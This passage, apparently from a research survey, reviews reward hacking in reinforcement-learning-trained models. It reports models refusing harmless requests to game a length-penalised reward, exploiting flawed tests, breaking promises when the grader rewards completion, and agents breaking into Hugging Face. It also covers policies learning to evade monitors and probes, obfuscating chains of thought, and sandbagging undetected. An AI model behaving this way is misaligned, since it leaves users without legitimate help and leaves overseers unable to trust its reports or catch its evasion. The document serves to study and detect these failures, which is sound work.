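The study trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the questions required the model to decide whether to answer or refuse. Hand-written rules determined the rewards for these questions, so the results show how models exploit superficial features of text more than how they exploit a learned judge. A model with 235 billion parameters then classified the trained models' replies. The table gives the percentage of replies to questions with clear-cut risk labels that it classed as reward hacking.

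| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to answer or refuse | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Decision and overlap with a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| The same, with a keyword check for visual details | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The first reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky request and deducts 3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gives 1.5 points for answering and deducts 1.5 for refusing. If a model can't tell which kind of request it has received, refusing earns more on average when the chance of risk is above one third. The reward also deducts 0.01 per word. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, the threshold drops to 23%. The length penalty is meant to discourage padding, but here it also encourages unnecessary refusals.

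Larger models probably recognise harmless requests more reliably, which would explain why they exploited this reward less. If only the gap in capability between model and scorer mattered, one might expect them to exploit it more, but this reward was a fixed rule, which is a poor stand-in for a judge. Even the 32-billion-parameter model's replies got a lower grade than the starting model's in 54.9% of cases with the first reward. When the reward also counted overlap with a reference answer, the average grade improved, but 26.4% of replies still got a lower grade than the starting model's. Some of these drops may only be noise in the grading.

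Adding the keyword check made exploitation more common at every size, because a reply can name objects in an image without using them to answer the question. When the 235-billion-parameter model checked visual claims during training on a separate set of chart questions, reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The paper attributes the difference to how reliable each check was. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ, and the same large model supplied part of the reward and then judged the outcome.

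A final test compared training algorithms on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other replies. With GRPO, 48–53% of replies counted as reward hacking. The figure was 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. The paper recommends GRPO when a reward is unreliable. However, GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward at 2 billion parameters, so it may have hacked less partly because it had optimised less by the end of training.

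## Whether the agent comes to aim at the score itself

Saying that an agent "wants" a high score can mean either that training makes behaviour more common when it scores well, or that the trained agent has some idea of the scorer and plans to get a high score from it. Everything described so far requires only the first. A robot can learn to open the wrong drawer without representing Robometer at all. An agent that plans for the score would be a bigger problem, because it could deliberately look for errors in the scorer that it never came across in training.

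### What a training update reinforces

Many of the agents in the last two sections learned by policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. For a prompt $x$, a sampled reply $y$ and a reward $r$, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the basic update direction as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token, and $h_t$ is the prompt and the text before that token. Each term in the sum is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the token more likely, and the reward sets how strongly the update pushes in that direction. PPO and GRPO refine this update but follow the same principle. The reward isn't an input to the policy, and the formula works just as well for a policy that doesn't represent that it is being scored.

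Reinforcement learning also works on a policy that has a notion of the score. In the basic formula, every token of a reply gets the same weight. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning includes a guess about what the grader checks, a high score makes both the guess and the answer more likely next time.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained this way. For example, a robot might get a reward, at the press of a button, for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward comes, the robot is probably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to deal with those. It may later find out about the button, but it hasn't been trained to want the button pressed. Turner also rejected the inference that selecting agents for reward must produce ones that seek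 it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for going to red objects.

The maze argument relies on reward and goal coinciding, which a scorer with errors does not guarantee. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of problems, and the second also gets the scorer to accept a wrong answer on half of the rest. The second agent averages 0.9 instead of 0.8, so training favours it. But an agent that plans for the score and one that merely has a habit of confident wording could both reach 0.9, so we could not distinguish them by their training scores.

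Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is a clear case, because it is built to aim at reward.

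Turner has also revised part of his argument and now considers it more likely that an agent will pursue reward directly. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training and so could hardly act for its sake. But language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen thoughts they already have. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an agent that both reliably prefers reward to the task when it can have only one and tries to influence the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. The experiment tested for tampering, however, and an agent can aim at a high score without altering the scorer.

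### Agents that search for the highest grade

Turner made a separate argument in 2022 about agents that do aim at a grade. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the actor aims only at a high grade, it will look for plans that make the grader predict an enormous number of diamonds, whether or not those plans would produce them. The grader could be a separate model or a function inside the agent's own planning. The argument concerns how a trained agent makes decisions, and Turner does not object to using grades in training.

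The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. Even if only one in $10^{15}$ fools the grader, 100,000 plans do. An agent that examines every plan will find them all, while one that thinks of three ordinary plans will almost certainly find none. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

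He therefore advised against building agents that care about grades, and illustrated the alternative with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. As long as the mother is cleverer than her son, both children study. But the approval-seeking child may eventually notice that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, rates him too highly when he spends time near the teacher. The other child's idea of hard work may also be flawed, but it doesn't have to withstand a search for flaws, because he isn't looking for them.

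### Replies to Turner

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the objection holds only against graders that are simple, are never updated, judge plans only by their consequences (ignoring, for example, whether a plan seems "sketchy"), and are applied to an extremely large space of plans. He also doubted that instilling values directly removes the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer may see an exploit in what the AI considers an ingenious way to make diamonds.

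Policy-gradient training meets only some of Byrnes's conditions. The language-model judges in the previous section stayed fixed, but the search was modest because a GRPO update typically compares a handful of replies to the same prompt. That was enough for Wang's half-billion-parameter policy to get almost every answer past one judge. Many small updates in the same direction can exploit a fixed scorer, even if the agent never searches a large space of plans. Because these updates take time, developers have a chance to revise the scorer during training, as Byrnes's reply suggests.

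Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how anyone would instill the right values. He thought instilling a goal exactly was as unrealistic as having a perfect overseer. If someone mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for them, the agent may come to value the pictures. Shah also argued that a grader need not be perfect if it is robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Turner answered that somewhat flawed values can still lead to good outcomes, because the agent uses them to choose its plans and does not look for plans that exploit their errors. Shah did not think this helped if the agent valued pictures of diamonds, because it would pursue them as hard as anything else it valued.

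This reply fits policy-gradient training best. The update uses the score even when it is wrong, so a false positive strengthens whatever led to it, including any values the agent is forming. The same training, possibly with the same scorer, would have to produce the agent Turner prefers. His distinction still matters after training. Suppose a scorer has 100 kinds of false positive and three of them came up in training. An agent that learned only habits has three faults, but one that aims at the score also has a reason to look for the other 97 whenever it expects a similar scorer.

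Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, argued that an AI that doesn't at least approximately pick the best-rated plan will lose to another developer's AI that does in a fair fight, such as economic competition from equal starting points. Turner thought the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement against the most misleading ones. Dai pointed out that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. An AI as competent as a whole society might also have to do as much searching as that society does.

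Dai is right that harder search is rewarded within training, provided it raises the score. Outside training, it is useful only if the score tracks something useful. The policy that got nearly everything past Wang's judge became much worse at maths, so few customers who check its answers would choose it. Dai's argument is stronger for agents that search hard for a real result, or for markets in which customers rely on the same faulty scorer.

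### Models that learn to predict their evaluator

Experiments can partly answer whether trained models represent their evaluator. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems with GRPO. The evaluator was a test program rather than a learned scorer. The reward was the share of tests passed, but the tests had three loopholes, one of which let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether the program really worked.

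Beigi and colleagues mainly studied a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters. They also trained Qwen versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, a Llama model with 8 billion and an OLMo model with 7 billion, and they noticed explicit reasoning about the tests in the larger models. They tracked three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could get through. Two judge models rated these abilities from 0 to 5, based on the model's written reasoning during training and its answers to direct questions about given solutions. Beigi and colleagues also looked for each ability in the network's internal activations. The table shows the training step at which each measure passed a fixed threshold.

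| What becomes common | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting the tests' verdict | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining an exploit | 103 | 96 |
| Exploiting the tests (measured by behaviour) | 164 | 164 |

By the end of training, the pass rate was 86% on the flawed tests but 12% on the complete tests, down from a peak of 49% near step 100. The model also assessed a fixed set of exploits at two points in training. At step 40, it rated 82% of them as correct solutions. At step 200, it rated 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

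These steps mark when something became frequent, which can be later than when it first happened. In one example from the paper, the model used the equal-to-anything object at step 40 and believed that this solved the problem. At step 140 it used the same trick, but noted that it did not solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway. Training therefore seems to have reinforced the exploit before the model understood it as one.

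A model can predict an evaluator without aiming to satisfy it, just as a student may know exactly what an examiner overlooks and still answer honestly. The intervention is better evidence that the model used its knowledge. Removing the directions for all three abilities from the activations lowered exploitation by 26 percentage points, while the model's coding accuracy without an evaluator barely changed, from 61% to 59%. It also led to fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests and more plain failures.

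In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a model that exploited flawed tests in 40% of its answers and switched its reward to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 3%, but direct questions still revealed the three abilities about as often as before. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time. An agent that aims at the score would behave like this, but so might one with a suppressed habit that training can quickly restore.

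### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether a model aims at the score. An agent that does so should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents contrast the grader with users because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too.

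They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more strongly followed the style the grader supposedly preferred, whether the conflicting preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents instead set two of those other preferences against each other, the resulting shift in style changed much less over training. The trend toward the grader's preference was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

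Another test made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. This comes close to Turner's test, because the late checkpoint mostly gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a model may keep a promise for other reasons, and the test didn't involve influencing the reward signal. The quotation marks are clearer evidence in this respect, since neither style helps with the task.

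To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to that model's weak training and to the starting model's existing lean towards the grader. If the method itself were biased towards the grader, it would overstate how much any one checkpoint aims at the score, but that bias would not easily explain why the effect grew during training. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

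Exploiting a scorer and aiming at the score may be connected. On one style feature, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to exploit its rewards shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 2 points, and the version trained to exploit its rewards by 15. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without learning to aim at graders' approval in general.

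The grader in the documents was an automated code checker with a simple, stated preference. A learned scorer's errors are harder to describe, even for its developers, so an agent would probably have more trouble forming accurate beliefs about them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

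In this case, the agents expected a language model to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The case therefore does not show agents exploiting a learned scorer, but it is relevant to what agents aim at because their beliefs about a scorer guided what they did.

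## Detecting exploitation before and during training

A developer can look for exploitation without knowing whether an agent aims at the score or has only learned a habit, because both kinds of agent can produce the same false positives. Looking takes the least effort before training, when only the scorer and the starting policy exist.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Developers often summarise a scorer's accuracy by its AUROC, the same quantity as Wang's AUC for judges. It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score.

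In the main drawer study of *CriticHack*, the starting policy's 512 attempts included 88 successes and 424 failures, which makes 37,312 pairs. The failure in 6,336 of these pairs is a wrong-drawer opening. In the other 30,976 it is a different failure, usually one in which the robot achieved little. The overall AUROC is therefore a weighted mean:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|}$$

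Here $W$ is the set of wrong-drawer failures, $N$ is the set of other failures, and $A_W$ and $A_N$ are the AUROCs of successes against each. With 72 wrong-drawer failures, $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914, but its AUROC against wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall AUROC is $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.85$, which looks good. It would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success.

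The weight $\lambda$ depends on the policy, so it changes during training. After training on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures made up about a third of all failures. With the same scorer and unchanged scores within each group, this shift alone would have lowered the overall AUROC to 0.79. A test set of a clumsy policy's attempts therefore makes a scorer look better than it will be after training.

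Reporting $A_W$ separately would have revealed the weakness, but $A_W$ doesn't predict the effect of training well. In the experiments where training adjusted only a small selector, $A_W$ had a correlation of 0.10 with the change in wrong-drawer failures across the Robometer drawer settings. The mean score of these failures minus the mean score of all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the same change.

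### A check on the starting policy's attempts

Under weak optimisation pressure, the reweighting formula depends on the same comparison with the average attempt, and *CriticHack* turns it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the scorer.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they can replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

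The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A person could label that few from video when no simulator can label them. The table shows the five drawer studies, where a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. The last column shows how much more wrong-drawer failures rose than they did under the true reward, in percentage points.

| Reward | Mean score, wrong drawer | Mean score, all attempts | Prediction | Extra rise |
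|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, main study | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 9.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 9.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 9.2 |
| Robometer, second study | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 5.3 |
| A corrected version of Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 0.0 |

The other four studies are the three with the cube arrangements described earlier and one with the corrected version of Robometer. In these, the researchers compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of right ones. The check flagged only the arrangement in which wrong stacks became more common, where they averaged 0.67 and right ones averaged 0.55.

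All nine predictions held. The researchers made seven of them before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's plain success score. The nine studies share two tasks and a few starting policies, so they are not independent tests. Still, someone who always predicted an increase would have been wrong four times.

The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Robometer's recipe scored wrong-drawer failures 0.07 above average and its plain success score put them 0.29 above average, yet training on either produced the same extra rise. The two scores use different scales, and the training algorithm rescaled its signal in every round, which probably removed much of the difference.

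Like the formula, the check can miss rare outcomes and is less reliable under strong pressure. An outcome that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 attempts. On the real robot, Robometer's scores for the starting policy averaged 0.59 on wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 across all attempts. The check would therefore have flagged Robometer there too, but the 0.59 average comes from only ten failures.

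### Predicting which loophole a policy finds

A judge may have many loopholes, and a developer would like to know which to fix first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses two measurements made before training to predict which ones the agent will find. The loopholes are patterns of text that a judge wrongly accepts as the answer to a maths problem, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

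The first measurement is the false-positive rate, $\text{FPR}$, which is how often the judge accepts the pattern. The second is the propensity, $\hat p$, which is how often the starting policy writes it. With $N$ replies per training step, the pattern's exposure is the expected number of times per step that the policy writes it and gets rewarded:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

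Lyu and colleagues used 256 replies per step. With that many replies, a pattern that appears in 2% of the policy's replies and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of replies has an exposure of 1.2 even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so the policy should find it later, if at all.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote any of the 14 patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 replies. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some answers replaced by the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. The two factors can then be separated, because a judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stays the same while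 the policy's propensity to write it changes.

They then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges, which saw both the correct answer and the policy's answer. Exploitation became established in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first, and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

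| Measure before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.97 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.94 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.85 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Does not distinguish patterns | 0.38 |

The last figure is below 0.5 because the policies exploited some of the more accurate judges more. All three starting policies learned to exploit one judge with an accuracy of 0.98, but only one learned to exploit the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which had an accuracy of 0.93. There were only four main judges, so this doesn't show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit.

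A quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained a pattern, which is a high proportion. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would give a different prediction from the false-positive rate alone or propensity alone. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in every run, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

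In four more runs, they blocked one pattern by rule and predicted which pattern the policy would find instead. Three predictions were right. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of all the policy's replies, so the pattern had little advantage over an average reply. Exposure doesn't include this comparison with the alternatives, though the comparison is the main part of the check for robots. A version of exposure that subtracts the average acceptance rate raised the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.99.

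In the main runs, patterns took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps in these runs, though some might in a longer run. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few other replies earn a reward and GRPO gives an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems.

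Exposure predicts only the first loophole. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most replies use the first pattern, another can spread only if it does better. Blocking the first loophole may not help for long. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the originally dominant pattern, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

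### Failures that nobody has named

Both methods need someone to name the types of failure beforehand, as the researchers in the drawer studies did. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 patterns from earlier work on judges, and their detectors ignore any reply that contains real mathematical work. Most of the replies that got past Wang's judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, so these detectors would miss them.

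Watching the highest-scoring attempts may help to find failures that nobody has thought of in advance. In the second drawer study, Robometer scored 20,992 attempts, and 13 of the 16 it scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. A person who watched those 16 videos would have noticed the problem. But most of these attempts came from policies that had already trained on a reward, and the starting policy's attempts give a much smaller set to search.

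### Held-out scorers and human labels

During training, a developer can have a second scorer rate samples of the policy's behaviour without using its ratings in the reward. Gao and colleagues used their gold scorer this way. If the training scorer's ratings rise while the second scorer's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training scorer.

The method misses errors that both scorers share, and it has no general error rate because the overlap varies between pairs of scorers. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge gave top grades to refusals based on invented rules, so the held-out score rose as the replies became useless. RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, so it would probably have been a poor check on Robometer too.

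Human labels avoid this if people can see what matters and know what to look for, but detecting a change in rare failures takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 14% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 labelled attempts from each of the two policies. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 from each.

### Outliers among policies and replies

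In 2022, Pan and colleagues proposed using anomaly detection to identify exploitation. Their detectors compare an unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, and flag the unknown policy if the probabilities differ too much. None of these baseline detectors was reliable; each had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task.

A policy can also move far from a trusted policy by learning the task properly. In the drawer studies, training on Robometer made wrong-drawer failures more common, but the resulting policies were about as far from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards that did not have this effect. No threshold on KL divergence could have separated the two groups.

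InfoRM, a method that Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for unusual replies instead of unusual policies. Its reward model has an information bottleneck, a layer that compresses each reply into a vector $z$ and keeps mainly what helps to predict people's preferences. Replies from over-optimised policies tended to lie away from the reference policy's replies in this space, so the method tracks how far the two groups separate. The group's 2025 successor uses the Mahalanobis distance,

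$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's vectors. This measures how unusual a reply is, given how much the reference policy's replies vary in each direction. The indicator is the share of replies beyond a cut-off.

A developer can choose a cut-off that only 1% of the reference policy's own replies exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate on those replies at 1%, but it doesn't guarantee how many exploits the indicator will catch. The indicator can miss a false positive that the reference policy already produces often, because such a reply is not an outlier. The drawer policy, for example, opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training. The indicator may also flag good replies of a new kind, because they can lie far from the reference policy's.

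### How well detectors transfer between sources

A language model can also read a transcript and estimate whether it contains reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put eleven public datasets of such behaviour into a common format, with 92,761 entries. They tested six general-purpose models, without extra training, on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Their definition of reward hacking is broader than scorer exploitation and includes, for example, overwriting the code that computes the reward.

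The strongest models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.960. At the standard threshold, they wrongly flagged 3.5% and 2.2% of clean transcripts, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35%.

These figures combine sources of very different difficulty, which can mislead in the same way as an AUROC over mixed failures. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long records of agents using tools. On these, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. Quan and colleagues point out that the sources also differ in length, type of task and labelling method, so the cause is uncertain. Still, many developers most need a detector for agents that use tools.

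Training a detector on some sources improved its average performance on others, but not its performance on every source. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The score for one source rose from 0.745 to 0.984, while the score for another, School of Reward Hacks, fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The detector also became more confident in some of its mistakes. In a separate test, a detector trained on multiple-choice questions reached an AUROC of 0.999 on such questions but performed at chance level (0.492) on free-form transcripts.

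A detector's performance also depends on which parts of the transcript it reads. Removing the written reasoning raised the small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set.

A false-alarm rate of 2.2% may be tolerable for monitoring a training run, because a developer can track the share of flagged replies instead of trusting each flag. With 256 replies per step, such a detector raises about six false alarms per step. If the policy starts to exploit the scorer in 1% of replies and the detector catches 90% of those, it flags about two more replies per step. That is too few to notice in one step, but over ten steps the total rises from about 56 to 79, which is unlikely to be chance. This works only if the false-alarm rate stays the same as the policy changes, which the benchmark's fixed transcripts can't test.

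### When the detector feeds the reward

Once a detector works, the obvious next step is to penalise whatever it flags. If $m(\tau)$ is the detector's suspicion and $w$ the weight of the penalty, training then maximises

$$\hat r(\tau) - w\,m(\tau).$$

This is another learned score, and its false positives are the exploits that the detector misses. Suppose honest successes make up 50% of a policy's replies and exploits 10%, and the detector catches 95% of the exploits. The missed exploits then make up 0.5% of replies, one hundredth the share of honest successes. If they score 0.3 higher than honest successes, the reweighting formula at $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies their odds against honest successes by about 400, making them about four times as common as honest successes.

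*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested such penalties on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with ten training runs for each design. In the main task, the model wrote programs and could cheat by redefining the function that tested them. Without a penalty, every run ended in exploitation. The detector, or monitor, was either a large language model judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. With a simple penalty based on either detector, most runs still ended in exploitation.

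The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked. The researchers also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards show why random errors do less harm. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. An exploit therefore earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 otherwise. If the monitor misses 10% of exploits, they earn 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, assuming that the model solved 35% of problems and the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of its attempts. Exploits become the better choice once the monitor misses more than a quarter of them. With random errors, the policy can't do anything to raise the share of misses, but with a real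 monitor it can learn which exploits get through. (Random errors are not harmless either. By the same arithmetic, a 70% accurate monitor leaves exploits with 1.4 and honest attempts with 0.65.)

Policies trained against the judge added reassuring text to their exploits. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of exploits without the judge and 29% with it, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trick explains the evasion.

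The probe failed in two stages. At first, the policies found exploits that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Later, when exploitation was already common, the policies' activations also shifted, so the probe rated a text as less suspicious than it would have using the original model's activations. The policies learned this even though the penalty was the only information they received from the probe.

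The evasion also worked on judges that had no part in the training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A held-out judge may therefore lose much of its value as a check.

More capable judges were about as accurate as less capable ones before training but lost less accuracy during it. Letting judges reason before judging helped one and hurt another. Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop exploitation, and stronger ones suppressed more of it. But when the penalty had double weight and was proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

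Screening drops flagged replies from training instead of penalising them. It brought no benefit when the judge did the flagging. When the probe did, screening prevented the shift in activations, but policies could still exploit errors that the probe had made from the start.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other tasks by lowering the monitors' thresholds, adding easier problems, and either using a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both improved monitors reduced exploitation to the level seen in training without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge reduced invented facts by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe by only 9. The paper concludes that no method fully removed exploitation without lowering performance, although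 the judge in the medical task seems to have come close.

### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It can make exploitation easy to detect. For example, the model trained by Beigi and colleagues wrote that its trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone.

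Penalizing suspicious reasoning can destroy its value as evidence of exploitation. The policy can avoid the penalty by no longer exploiting the reward or by no longer writing about it, and the second may be much easier to learn. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that policies trained with such penalties can keep exploiting the reward while obfuscating their reasoning, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* notes.

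OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. However, it had accidentally let some graders score chains of thought, which affected released models. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

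A model's reasoning can become less informative even when it is kept out of the reward. OpenAI had earlier reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) then reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

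OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as also reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over “unchecked alien intelligence”* quotes the card as calling the decline "substantial".

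The cause is unclear. Penalties on outputs alone may also obscure a model's reasoning, according to research that the monitor study cites, so hiding the chain of thought from graders might not fully protect it. Greater general capability could have the same effect. The trend has continued. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

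## Limiting how far the agent may move from known behaviour

A developer who can't find or correct a scorer's errors can limit how far training moves the policy from a reference policy. The scorer has probably learned from behaviour much like the reference policy's, so its scores are most reliable for similar behaviour. But better behaviour may differ more from the reference policy's, so any such limit risks giving up some performance.

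### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

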